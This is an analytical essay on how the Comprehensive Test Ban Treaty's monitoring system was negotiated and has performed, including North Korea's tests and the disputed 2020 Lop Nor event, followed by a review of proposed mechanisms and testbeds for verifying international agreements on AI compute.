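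The United States wanted the centre only to process the data and pass them on, because it feared that anything more would take judgement away from governments. Many non-aligned countries wanted the centre to analyse everything. Ralph Alewine, the American who coordinated this part of the talks, set out three options in February 1996. The centre could leave the screening of events to each country, screen them automatically by agreed criteria, or have its own experts evaluate the events that remained after screening. With expert evaluation, the standard package of data would shrink from 50–100 megabytes a day to 5–10.

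Germany sided with the non-aligned countries. It argued that expert evaluation was no more of a political verdict than the other options, since all of them involved some technical screening, and that it would be absurd for every country to pay for the same work. The final arrangement is closest to automatic screening, and governments can ask for help with their own analysis. The Group's research offered little guidance on this choice because it had hardly dealt with identifying events.

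### Three networks without a comparable trial

Negotiators had about two years to decide what to build and where for the technologies that the Group had not studied, with no worldwide trials to guide them. They largely agreed on four technologies towards the end of 1994, and on most of the numbers a year later. The table compares the position at the end of 1995 with the treaty, using figures from the Acronym Institute's reports.

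| Network | Stations under discussion, end of 1995 | Stations in the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 50 |
| Auxiliary seismic | 100–150 | 120 |
| Hydroacoustic (underwater sound) | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | 70 | 60 |
| Radionuclide | 75–100 | 80 |

Negotiators disagreed most widely about the radionuclide network. The United States, France and Britain wanted 75 or 100 fixed detectors. Russia wanted only 20, with three specially equipped aircraft to investigate suspicious events. Negotiators also disagreed about whether to monitor noble gases such as xenon, which can escape from an underground test even when the rock traps radioactive particles. Xenon-133 has a half-life of about five days, so only an eighth of it remains after 15 days and it must be detected quickly. China thought noble-gas detectors unnecessary. The negotiators eventually planned them for 40 of the 80 stations.

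China and Pakistan also wanted the system to have its own satellites, and sensors for the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. Most governments agreed that satellite data would be useful but would not pay for a dedicated network. According to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), the treaty's Executive Council can add such technologies later by consensus.

The three non-seismic networks could follow the seismic model and share its data centre. But having a working data centre did not establish how many infrasound stations were needed or how well they would detect an explosion. In *Monitoring a CTBT*, written during the talks, Ringdal called seismic monitoring the most developed of the four technologies and gave the Group much of the credit.

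There is some evidence that haste left the design work incomplete. The Group's 100-station design had few auxiliary stations in the oceans and relied on the underwater network to fill the gap, but its planners had not calculated how well the two networks would work together. They left that calculation to meetings scheduled for the following weeks.

The pace of construction does not clearly show that the lack of trials held back the other three networks. According to the EMSC, a European association of seismological institutes, by 2010 the treaty's organisation had certified about 76 per cent of the seismic stations, 74 per cent of the radionuclide stations and 68 per cent of the infrasound stations, as well as ten of the 11 hydroacoustic stations. If the lack of trials had caused serious delays, the seismic network should have been well ahead. However, construction also depends on money and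 on permission from host countries, and certifying a station does not show that the original design was good.

### How much testing to ban

Negotiators had to decide whether a "comprehensive" ban would still allow any nuclear explosions, and in 1994 and early 1995 the nuclear powers were discussing how large these could be. The United States wanted to allow 1.8 kilograms of explosive yield, enough for one kind of safety test. Britain reportedly wanted 40 to 50 kilograms, Russia 10 tonnes and France 100 to 300 tonnes. China officially opposed any threshold, but was said to prefer several hundred tonnes if there had to be one.

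The monitoring system could not have enforced most of these limits. Its designers had a yield of about 1 kiloton in mind, more than 500,000 times the American limit. The system also could not guarantee that it would detect every explosion under a complete ban. If governments had chosen the treaty's scope to match what seismologists could verify, they would have set a threshold, as the United States proposed in 1960.

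The negotiators chose a zero-yield limit mainly because they could not agree on any other. In May 1995, days after governments had extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, China tested again. In June, France announced that it would resume testing, which caused an international outcry, and the Pentagon began to push for the treaty to allow tests of up to 500 tonnes. The other nuclear powers would not accept the low American limit, and non-nuclear countries opposed a high one.

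France announced its support for a complete ban on 10 August, and President Clinton did the same the next day. Clinton's decision was based partly on scientific advice about weapons, not on seismology. A panel of 14 nuclear and security experts had advised the US Department of Energy that tests below 1 kiloton would do little to keep existing weapons safe. Britain accepted a complete ban in September. President Yeltsin endorsed it in October, although Russian negotiators did not accept the treaty's wording until the following May.

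China separately demanded that the treaty allow nuclear explosions for civil purposes such as mining, although it had never carried out any. Almost every other country objected, partly because nobody could verify that such an explosion had no military value. Under a compromise devised by Canada, a conference held ten years after the treaty takes effect may consider permitting these explosions, but only by consensus, and another conference would then have to amend the treaty, also by consensus. This let China say that the question remained open, while the other countries could be fairly sure that the explosions would stay banned.

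### Inspections and national intelligence

In December 1994 a group of experts on inspections reported that two important signs of an underground test, aftershocks and escaping xenon, would be lost unless inspectors looked for them within a month. The United States used this finding to argue for fast inspections, which would go ahead unless a majority of the Executive Council voted to stop them. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and Israel feared that other countries would use inspections to spy on their military sites, and wanted the council to approve each inspection before it began. The experts' findings could not settle this dispute, because it also depended on how much spying governments should risk to collect the evidence.

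This dispute became tied to another over intelligence. The United States insisted that a government should be able to request an inspection based on data from its own satellites and other national sources. One argument was that a cheating government could calculate its chances of evading a network of known stations, but not of evading unknown sensors. The Clinton administration also had to consider the Senate, because the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were expected to declare the treaty unverifiable if they could not use their own information. China and Pakistan replied that only a few countries had such sources, and that those countries could use them selectively. South Africa suggested that governments give the treaty organisation their unprocessed data to evaluate, but the United States rejected the compromise.

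The solution was a trade. China accepted national information as long as governments obtained it in line with generally recognised principles of international law, a condition Russia took to exclude espionage. In return, China wanted inspections to require more than a simple majority of the 51-member Executive Council. It preferred two-thirds, or 34 votes, but would accept three-fifths. The committee's chair, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, had proposed a simple majority, which is 26. In August 1996 the United States and China settled on 30 votes.

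Those four extra votes mattered to China because it was counting likely allies of the United States. North America and Western Europe have ten seats on the council, and Eastern Europe has seven. If all 17 voted for an inspection, they would need nine more votes to reach 26 and 13 more to reach 30. The treaty also requires inspectors to reach the site within a week of a request, so that evidence isn't lost through delay.

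### The list of 44 states and India's veto

The question of when the treaty should take effect had no technical answer either. Only eight countries would give up military options they still had: the five recognised nuclear powers, plus India, Israel and Pakistan. A treaty that could take effect without them might bind everyone except the states that mattered most, but requiring all eight to ratify would let any one of them block it.

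Several governments had suggested ways around this. Iran proposed that 65 of 68 listed states with nuclear facilities would be enough. Australia proposed a conference at which the states that had ratified could waive the requirement after two years. But Britain, China and Russia, supported by Pakistan and Egypt, insisted that all eight must join. The United States would have preferred a more flexible rule but was concentrating on inspections. On 20 June 1996 Ramaker offered a four-stage procedure designed to prevent a permanent veto, but Britain and Russia rejected it at once. His text of 28 June required ratification by 44 named states, including all eight.

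On the same day in June, India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, had announced that India would not sign. India wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarmament by a fixed date, and they had refused. She had also indicated that India would let others adopt the treaty as long as it did not depend on India's accession, but the list of 44 made it do so. India was angrier still in August, when the negotiators reopened a text they had declared closed to give China the 30-vote requirement it wanted.

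The Conference on Disarmament takes decisions by consensus, so India was able to block the text by itself. It then refused to let the committee attach the text to its report. India and Iran also stopped the Conference from sending the report to the UN General Assembly without the text. On 22 August Belgium got around the veto by asking the secretariat to circulate the text as a Belgian document. Australia took it to New York the same day.

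Ghose protested a week later, at the meeting where Dahlman presented the results of the Group's third test. She said that a delegation could circulate anything as its national position, even "a week-old newspaper, a fairy story", but that the committee had specifically agreed not to transmit this text. But India had no veto in the General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. The Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against and five abstentions.

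### Did the research make the treaty possible?

In his speech on 29 August, Dahlman drew lessons from 20 years of work. He thought the Group had benefited from having only two mandates, both broad and long-term, and from being free to organise itself. Laboratories in the participating countries had done most of the work, and the worldwide tests had produced results that paper studies could not have. The Group had kept the same basic design while adopting new technology as it became available. Leaders of the Group later put most weight on the commitment of scientists and institutions in many countries, who supplied much of the money and effort. They also valued the scientists' official link to the diplomats in Geneva.

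Dahlman also listed failures. He said the Group should have organised regional workshops much earlier, and that the Conference had given it too little guidance about what the system needed to do. He also told the diplomats that technical work makes real progress only when governments want results, and that the Group's work had been slow while there was no realistic prospect of a ban. He thought that in those years it had been useful mainly for keeping discussion of verification going.

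That last point supports the view that political change produced the treaty and science only made it quicker to write. Seismologists had met the American requirement of 1963 by the late 1960s, and no ban followed. The Group's biggest advances, the exchange of waveforms and then of continuous data, came after Soviet policy changed and the Cold War ended. When the negotiations opened, most technical questions already had well-known answers, but the delegates still spent much of the first year going back to first principles. No seismic test could settle their hardest disputes, which were over the scope of the ban, inspections and entry into force. They also accepted three monitoring networks that had never had a worldwide trial, so they might have accepted an untested seismic network as well.

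But even if the research only saved time, that may have mattered. The General Assembly had asked for a treaty in 1996, and the Acronym Institute notes that the US Congress had set a deadline too. Elections in Russia and the United States that year could have brought in governments opposed to a ban. The final text was ready only in mid-August, after weeks of bargaining over a few votes on the Executive Council. If the delegates had still been arguing over the number of seismic stations or the data centre, they might not have finished in time.

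The evidence that political change led to the talks is much stronger than the evidence that the Group's work made them succeed. The research clearly gave the treaty a better monitoring system, with a prototype already running, but it is less clear that there would have been no treaty without the research.

Government records from 1993 could help settle the question. If officials in Washington, Moscow or Paris made their agreement to negotiate depend on the results of the 1991 test, the research did more than save time. If they discussed only the Non-Proliferation Treaty and their own testing programmes, it probably did not. Records from 1996 might show whether any government would have refused to sign without a tested seismic system.

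Drafts of the treaty show that negotiators agreed on the primary seismic stations in August 1995 and on most of the other networks by December. This gap of a few months probably understates the time saved by two decades of seismic research, because the other networks borrowed the seismic system's structure and so benefited from the same research. A fairer comparison would separate the time negotiators spent choosing stations from the time they spent on the data centre, the communications and the rules for access, which all four networks shared.

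## Nuclear tests since 1996: did the network perform as the research predicted?

When the Vienna data centre took over in 2000, seismologists expected that the treaty's network could monitor unconcealed underground explosions down to about half a kiloton. The CTBTO, which runs the network, now gives almost exactly the same limit, about 500 tonnes, or roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb (*Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, 2026). *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German research institute SWP, describes this as better than intended, because the designers were aiming at 1 kiloton. By February 2026 the CTBTO had certified 307 of the 337 planned facilities.

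The network does much better than this in some places. Richards reported in 2000 that it was essentially complete around the test sites in Nevada and Novaya Zemlya, where it could typically detect events below magnitude 2.5. That magnitude corresponds to a yield of about 3 tonnes under the formula for Kazakhstan and about 18 tonnes under the one for Nevada, although seismologists derived both formulas from much larger explosions.

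Western China, which includes the Lop Nor test site, is closer to the official figure. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) counted more than 5,000 events that the data centre had listed in and around the region since 2003. The number of earthquakes normally rises steadily as magnitude falls, but in this list it starts to drop below the expected number at about magnitude 4. Below that level, the centre's routine methods miss many real events, and the shortfall grows as the events get smaller.

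### Six declared tests in North Korea

The prototype data centre recorded nuclear explosions by India and Pakistan in 1998. North Korea then tested in October 2006, May 2009, February 2013, January and September 2016, and September 2017. Ringdal and colleagues report that the yields grew over the series, and that the treaty's network detected all six. The data centre analysed each test, and the CTBTO quickly reported the results to the signatories in special sessions.

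The test of 9 October 2006 was the most demanding for the network, because most estimates put the yield below 1 kiloton and the network was unfinished. According to Scientific American, seismometers around the world recorded the explosion at magnitude 4.2. The Kazakhstan formula converts that magnitude to about 0.5 kilotons and the Nevada formula to about 2.2, so seismologists needed to know something about the local rock before they could say how badly the test had gone.

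An incomplete network therefore detected a test of about the size that the complete one was meant to detect. This was a good result but not a surprising one, because calculations in the 1990s had put the detection threshold below magnitude 4 for virtually all of Eurasia. The network might have missed the same explosion under a remote southern ocean, where the threshold was higher.

Identification was harder because about 20 earthquakes of magnitude 4.2 or more occur every day. *Scientific American* notes that seismologists might not have picked this event out immediately if North Korea had not announced a test beforehand. The recordings showed that seismologists could use stations in the region to tell even a small explosion from an earthquake, provided they knew the local geology well. The recordings could not prove that this explosion was nuclear.

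With the larger tests, seismologists could work out in some detail what had happened at the source. About eight and a half minutes after the sixth test, a smaller event occurred at the site. British government scientists modelled it along with announced nuclear tests in *Calculating Full Moment Tensor Solutions using Earthquake and Announced Nuclear Test Datasets* (Ogden, Selby and colleagues, 2025). Their method finds the combination of expansion, contraction and slip that best reproduces the recorded waves. Expansion made up at least half of the source in every explosion. In the smaller event, contraction made up 54 per cent, and the overall pattern fitted the closing of a horizontal opening, as when a cavity collapses.

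Governments still disagreed about smaller events nearby. Later that month, China's earthquake administration called a magnitude 3.4 event in North Korea a suspected explosion, while a South Korean official thought it was natural. The Jerusalem Post's *Two seismic events in North Korea 'unlikely man-made'* reported that the CTBTO's head at the time thought the magnitude 3.4 event was probably not an explosion and compared it to the earlier collapse.

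The six tests are limited evidence of how the network would perform against a government that was cheating. North Korea announced all of them and used the same site each time, so after the first, seismologists knew where to look and had recordings of earlier tests for comparison.

### The disputed event of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 a senior American official, Thomas DiNanno, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and used decoupling to hide its tests. He also said China was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the test-ban treaty. Eleven days later another official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the time of the alleged test as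 09:18 GMT and its magnitude as 2.75.

China called the accusation "completely groundless" and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would do so.

The CTBTO first said that its network had detected nothing that day with the characteristics of a nuclear test. On 17 February Floyd (2026) added that the network had recorded "two very small seismic events", 12 seconds apart, at 09:18. He said they were far below the 500-tonne level and that the data alone could not establish their cause with confidence.

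Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the second statement mentioned events that the first had left out. A likely explanation is that the data centre lists an event in its final bulletin only if several stations record consistent signals, and Osugi reports that only one of the treaty's stations recorded these two. Kitov found just one listed event in the region that day, more than an hour later and with a magnitude of 3.87. Finding the small signals required searching the recordings around the right time.

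The station was an array in Kazakhstan, about 720 km from Lop Nor. When it opened in 2000, Richards predicted that it would detect small events in western China, and it did. But a single array locates events poorly. At that distance, an error of five degrees in the estimated direction would shift the estimated location by about 63 km.

The CTBTO's two approximate locations for the event are about 59 km apart, and Osugi puts both well over 100 km from the test site. SWP instead places the event directly beneath the site and mentions recordings from national stations, but does not present them. NORSAR also found a signal from the Lop Nor region but could not locate its source precisely.

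### Explosion, earthquake or collapse?

NORSAR measured strong P waves relative to the S waves, which is what seismologists expect from an explosion. It warned that natural earthquakes can show the same pattern, especially when only one good station records them, and concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Osugi found no announcement that anyone had detected radioactive material from the event. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found the satellite images inconclusive too.

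SWP also calls the evidence inconclusive, but it is more suspicious. It argues that the double signal matches neither an earthquake nor a typical mining blast, and that the second part could come from the collapse of a cavity used to muffle an explosion. A collapse is physically plausible, but nobody has published an analysis of this signal like the one that identified the North Korean collapse. That analysis used waves with periods of about 17 to 50 seconds, which would be extremely weak for an event of magnitude 2.75. An explosion and the collapse of its cavity should also have the same location, and the two parts of this signal were located 59 km apart. That distance may only reflect the limits of a single station, so it does not rule out a collapse.

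The estimated yield depends on whether the explosion took place in a cavity. NORSAR calculated 3 to 15 tonnes, and SWP reports an American estimate of 10. Both are consistent with an ordinary explosion, for which the Kazakhstan formula gives about 5 tonnes at magnitude 2.75. Decoupling would make the true yield larger by an uncertain factor. Kitov cites trials in which tunnel-like cavities weakened the signal from chemical explosions by a factor of 5 to 10. Liang reports that a 2012 review of the treaty's technical issues by the US National Academies estimated a factor of 20 to 40 for hard rock and gave 70, in salt, as the highest on record. The table shows the apparent yields multiplied by these factors.

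| Assumed cavity | Decoupling factor | True yield if it looks like 3 tonnes | If it looks like 10 tonnes | If it looks like 15 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| Tunnel-like | 5–10 | 15–30 | 50–100 | 75–150 |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20–40 | 60–120 | 200–400 | 300–600 |
| Large cavity in salt | 70 | 210 | 700 | 1,050 |

China's earlier tests at Lop Nor were in granite and other rock, so the salt figures probably do not apply. The remaining estimates range from 3 to 600 tonnes. SWP takes 200 to 400 tonnes as the true yield and argues that this is too much for a permitted experiment with chemical explosives, so the explosion was probably nuclear. But the argument is close to circular, because the high yield comes from assuming that China was hiding a test. Without that assumption, the signal could have come from 10 tonnes of chemical explosives or a small earthquake.

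This uncertainty matters because the military value of such a test depends on its yield. According to Liang's summary of the National Academies review, tests below 100 tonnes could help a country check the safety of its weapons or develop simple low-yield ones, and tests between 100 tonnes and 1 kiloton could let it try out improved designs. *Advances in Monitoring Nuclear Weapon Testing*, by the seismologists Richards and Kim (2009), had been more reassuring, arguing that no nation could expect to hide a militarily significant test. That claim is reasonable for a new nuclear power trying to prove a full-sized weapon, but harder to defend for an experienced one that can learn something useful from a test of a few hundred tonnes.

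### Finding smaller events does not explain them

The network's performance in the North Korean tests and the 2020 event roughly matched what the research predicted. The network detects ordinary explosions at or somewhat below the size its designers had in mind, even with stations missing. A magnitude 2.75 event produces a P wave about 28 times weaker than the first North Korean test did. At that size, detection depends on having a good station nearby, and one station is rarely enough to identify the source.

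Seismologists can find more of these small events by using the recording of an earlier event as a template and searching new recordings for signals with a similar shape. A template can pick out a signal that is barely stronger than the noise, or even weaker. Kitov says this lowers the detection threshold by a factor of about ten. Liang cites an estimate by two experts at Livermore that templates could reveal explosions of a few tonnes or less at known test sites. The method works best when the new event is near the earlier one, so it would be less useful if a government moved to a new site.

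Kitov tried it on the treaty network's recordings for 21 to 23 June 2020, before he knew the time of the alleged test. Using 76 earlier events as templates, his program found 30 events in a region where the routine bulletin had almost none. Most were in places with a history of activity, and 20 of the 30 occurred between 06:00 and 15:00 GMT, which suggested to him that mines and other industry had caused most of them. An analyst would still have to check them all. The disputed signals at 09:18 also fell within those hours, but that is weak evidence for a mining blast, since a nuclear test crew might work similar hours.

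Analysts can also use templates to check an accusation based on other evidence. The Swedish scientist Lars-Erik De Geer inferred from radioactive traces that North Korea had carried out small tests in April and May 2010. In *Seismological Constraints on Proposed Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in Particular Regions*, Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012) searched the recordings of a station in north-eastern China for the five days he had proposed and found no matching signals. This counts against an ordinary explosion near the known test site on those days, but a sufficiently small or well-muffled one could have gone undetected.

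The most useful additional evidence about the 2020 event would have come from the site itself. The treaty provides for consultations and on-site inspections, but governments cannot use either until it enters into force. Osugi also suggests that voluntary notice of large chemical explosions could have prevented the suspicion. That seems unlikely, because the treaty asks for notice only of explosions of 300 tonnes or more, and an ordinary chemical explosion that produced this signal would have been far smaller.

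Inspectors may search up to 1,000 square kilometres, which would not have covered both of the CTBTO's locations, let alone the test site as well, so a government would have needed satellite images or other intelligence to choose where to send them. It would also have had to request an inspection within weeks, before any xenon decayed and aftershocks died away. The United States made its accusation public more than five years later, when inspectors could still have looked for a cavity or longer-lived radioactive material but would have lost some of the best evidence.

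Direct access has not been easy to arrange outside the treaty either. SWP reports that the Biden administration invited observers from the other recognised nuclear powers to the Nevada test site, but that China and Russia declined. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the United States and China were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites.

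The United States has also resumed decoupling experiments. On 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*, 2026). The explosion was in a tunnel and imitated a decoupled nuclear test, according to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026). Measurements from such experiments could narrow the range of decoupling factors in the table, but could not show whether there was a cavity at Lop Nor in 2020.

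## Research on verifying AI agreements: what has been designed and what has been tested

Seismometers in other countries can detect an underground explosion whether or not the government responsible cooperates, but training an AI model produces no comparable signal. Satellites can show a large new building with a heavy power supply, but nobody outside can tell what its computers are calculating. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, therefore expect little from remote monitoring. They concentrate on cooperative verification, in which the monitored country helps prove that it is keeping the rules.

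### What an agreement might limit

Nobody knows what rules governments would agree on, so researchers work with examples. A common one is a limit on the size of a training run, the process in which a model learns from data. Size is measured in arithmetic operations and depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast they work and for how long. In a hypothetical case, 5,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. That many chips take up space, draw a lot of power and exchange large amounts of data, and inspectors can look for all three.

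An agreement might instead restrict what the chips do, for example by allowing inference (running a finished model to answer requests) but not training. Most AI chips can do both, so counting them does not show which they are being used for. The best evidence is the data traffic between chips, which is much heavier in training than in answering text requests.

Violations of deployment rules leave the least physical evidence. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) lists rules such as allowing only approved models to run or banning the use of models for covert influence campaigns. An approved model and a banned one can use the same chips and power, so a verifier would need records of which model ran and what it produced.

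Limits on training are prominent in this research partly because inspectors could check them. Scher and Thiergart (2024) acknowledge this in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They call the size of a training run a rough proxy for danger. They expect developers to need less compute (processing power) to train a dangerous model as algorithms improve, and they think further training or heavy use of an existing model could also be dangerous.

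*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that a country's declared work is what the country says it is, and that the country is not doing undeclared large-scale work in known or hidden data centres. The paper covers only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months.

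### How the proposed mechanisms work

The simplest mechanism is a register of chips. Owners tell a regulator which chips they have and where, inspectors check a random sample at each declared data centre, and cameras and gate controls show whether any chips leave. Scher and Thiergart note that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so new chips are fairly easy to track. Millions of older chips are already in use with no central record. Scher and Thiergart still prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because satellite images are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one.

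A chip could also prove its location remotely. Servers in several places send it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the servers time the exchange. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away, since the signal has to travel both ways. Each server's timing places the chip somewhere inside a circle, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. Seismic stations locate earthquakes in a similar way, but their circles show an estimated distance rather than a maximum. The method gives a rough location at best, and only if the key stays secret.

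Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to establish how the chips are used. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, and the training run in the example above needs 10.8 million. If inspectors can confirm how the chips were used in 95 per cent of the available hours, about 1.1 million chip-hours remain unconfirmed, a tenth of what the run needs. But ten such data centres would together have enough unconfirmed chip-hours for the whole run. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train one model across many distant sites with little loss of efficiency, so they think verification has to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

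Power meters and other sensors can help with this accounting. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could briefly examine the code for a permitted task, record how much power the chips draw, and afterwards check only that the power use still matched. Without this baseline, Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings could reliably distinguish training from inference if a government was trying to deceive the inspectors.

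Another option is to divide a data centre's chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else. When several groups train one model together, they must keep sharing the adjustments each has calculated. For a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, at two bytes each, one set of adjustments is 200 gigabytes. At 10 megabytes a second, sending it to another group would take more than five hours, while sending a text reply of a few kilobytes would take less than a millisecond.

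Scher and Thiergart think this could be one of the most effective options if governments need verification soon. It uses existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see any code. However, the limits could also prevent permitted work with images or video, and could become less effective if training methods change.

A verifier could record the traffic instead of limiting it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose placing devices called network taps on every data cable between a group of chips and the outside world. Each tap calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the data. Nobody can reconstruct the data from its fingerprint, but if anyone later alters the data, the fingerprint no longer matches. The operator keeps the data and the verifier receives only the fingerprints. The verifier later picks some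 records, and the operator must submit the originals to a secure facility for checking.

There, computers repeat the declared calculation to see whether it gives the declared result. Repeating everything would take another data centre, so the verifier relies on random samples. If a fraction f of the records is false, the chance of finding at least one false record in n checks is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

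If one record in 100 is false, 300 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one. If only one in 1,000 is false, 300 checks give a 26 per cent chance, and the verifier needs about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance. As in seismology, small violations are harder to find. Cankaya relies on such checks for deterrence, since a government that wants to cheat secretly has to escape detection every time.

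Recomputation also needs exact records. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. Cankaya proposes that operators log the type of chip, the software, how they divided the work among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together, so that another computer can reproduce the calculation exactly. Cankaya has built a slow proof of concept.

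The secure facility is the harder problem, because it would handle one country's most secret models with a rival's equipment in the room. Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order". Cankaya proposes at least three small clusters of computers, with one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each would run the same calculation, and the facility would release the result only if all the clusters produced the same answer.

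Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the facility unnecessary. They let an operator prove mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data behind it. They are currently slow. In one experiment Cankaya cites, a chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of about 2,000 word fragments through a fairly small language model. The pass normally takes a fraction of a second.

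Verification could also use security features built into the chips. Some chips already have a secure mode that runs only approved code and issues a signed statement of what it ran. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any verification mechanism, but governments would have to trust the chips' suppliers and might need to replace insecure chips. An alternative is to put a separate security processor beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. This processor can be much slower than the AI chip, which makes it easier to design, and technicians could add it to chips already in use.

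Finally, inspectors can question staff, and employees can report violations. Baker and colleagues count interviews, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence as three of six "layers" of verification. The others are security features in chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. In principle, each layer could verify compliance without the others, so an agreement that used several would not depend on any one of them. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could leak secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power, which is partly why they would restrict it to large-scale computing.

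A failed check could result from cheating, a hardware fault or an error in the checking software, so it would not prove a violation. Cankaya thinks an agreement would collapse if governments treated every mismatch as deliberate. Governments would have to agree in advance how to investigate mismatches. The disputed seismic signals of June 2020 raised the same problem.

### How soon, and how sure

Scher and Thiergart give the most specific timetable. The table shows some of their rough estimates from November 2024.

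| Mechanism | Time needed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, with inspectors counting them | Under a year | Governments must admit foreign inspectors |
| Joint monitoring of what enters and leaves a data centre | Under two years | Inspectors need continuous access |
| Locating chips remotely by timing their replies | Two to four years | Chips must keep their secret keys safe |
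| Security processor added to existing chips | One to two years to develop, another to produce and fit | Both sides must trust the processor and its enclosure |
| Equivalent security inside new AI chips | Three to five years | Replacing a large share of the chips in use takes more than a year |

Two years later, security hardware for existing chips is still at the prototype stage. This is only weak evidence against the estimates, because they were made assuming much stronger political support than the field has had.

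The reports disagree about how much governments could verify today. Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to very soon, because physical access to data centres can often make up for missing technology. Harack and colleagues say governments could not currently verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect only limited verification even then.

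Much of this difference comes from political assumptions. Harack and colleagues assume that a treaty might cover secret military and intelligence work, where governments would be least willing to admit inspectors. Scher and Thiergart assume there will be enough political will to let inspectors in.

Researchers also disagree about tamper-proofing. Scher and Thiergart consider the security processor in its enclosure especially promising. Cankaya, who also works at MIRI, doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee such protection against a highly capable state, and so relies on guards, cameras and inspections. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) found no consensus on whether monitoring built into hardware could work between rival states. The most optimistic experts thought this would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic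 thought it was impossible.

Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective. Baker and colleagues agree that governments could introduce them with little preparation, but think it is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

The reports' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because their authors overlap. Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage co-wrote both the Oxford and RAND papers. Baker, Brundage, Harack, Scher and Trager all took part in the expert discussion that informed the UN brief. MIRI also has a strong view on policy. Its *Summary* (2026) of its own report says that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. It also says that AI capabilities are still advancing faster than evaluators'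 ability to test them, so a rule requiring models to pass safety tests would be hard to apply even with perfectly secure hardware.

### What researchers have built and tried

Lucid Computing is running the most ambitious test under way, in Europe. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), by another company, Amodo, describes it briefly. According to Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the equipment is in a government-funded research institute that Lucid does not name. Lucid builds the system, and the institute controls the work of a red team, testers who try to defeat it.

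The first version uses two servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each. It is meant to verify where the chips are, what work they do and which model they have loaded. A security device in each server starts before the main computer, checks the components' built-in software and signs the power readings. Other equipment restricts and measures network traffic. A separate computer compares the results with the operator's signed list of jobs and issues a receipt.

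Lucid's targets include estimating compute from power use to within 10 per cent and detecting any unauthorised move of the chips. The project is to last 18 months. Lucid described the project at the start, before it had any results, and has promised to publish failures as well as successes.

The institute writes the test plan without showing it to Lucid in advance. The Group's third technical test also had separate evaluators, but no adversarial test of the whole network. Lucid's project includes such a test from the start, though with only two servers. Lucid acknowledges that nobody knows how to scale the system to 100,000 chips, that the system cannot detect undeclared chips, and that it is not good enough for a treaty.

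Amodo, an engineering firm in Sheffield, is building its own pilot, which combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of newer Nvidia H200 chips. It has also begun experiments on wiping chips' memory. According to Lucid, Amodo reviewed the field and found that the algorithms had progressed significantly, but that work on securing the recomputation servers and ensuring correct installation of the taps was behind schedule, and that red-teaming of recomputation had not started.

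Other efforts are smaller. Hausenloy and Li built an AI inspector, described by Cankaya, that used readings such as power, memory use and temperature to judge whether chips were training a model or running one. In its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*, Lucid Computing offers researchers free access to a cabinet in a Californian data centre if they commit to publishing their results, but it does not guarantee any AI chips.

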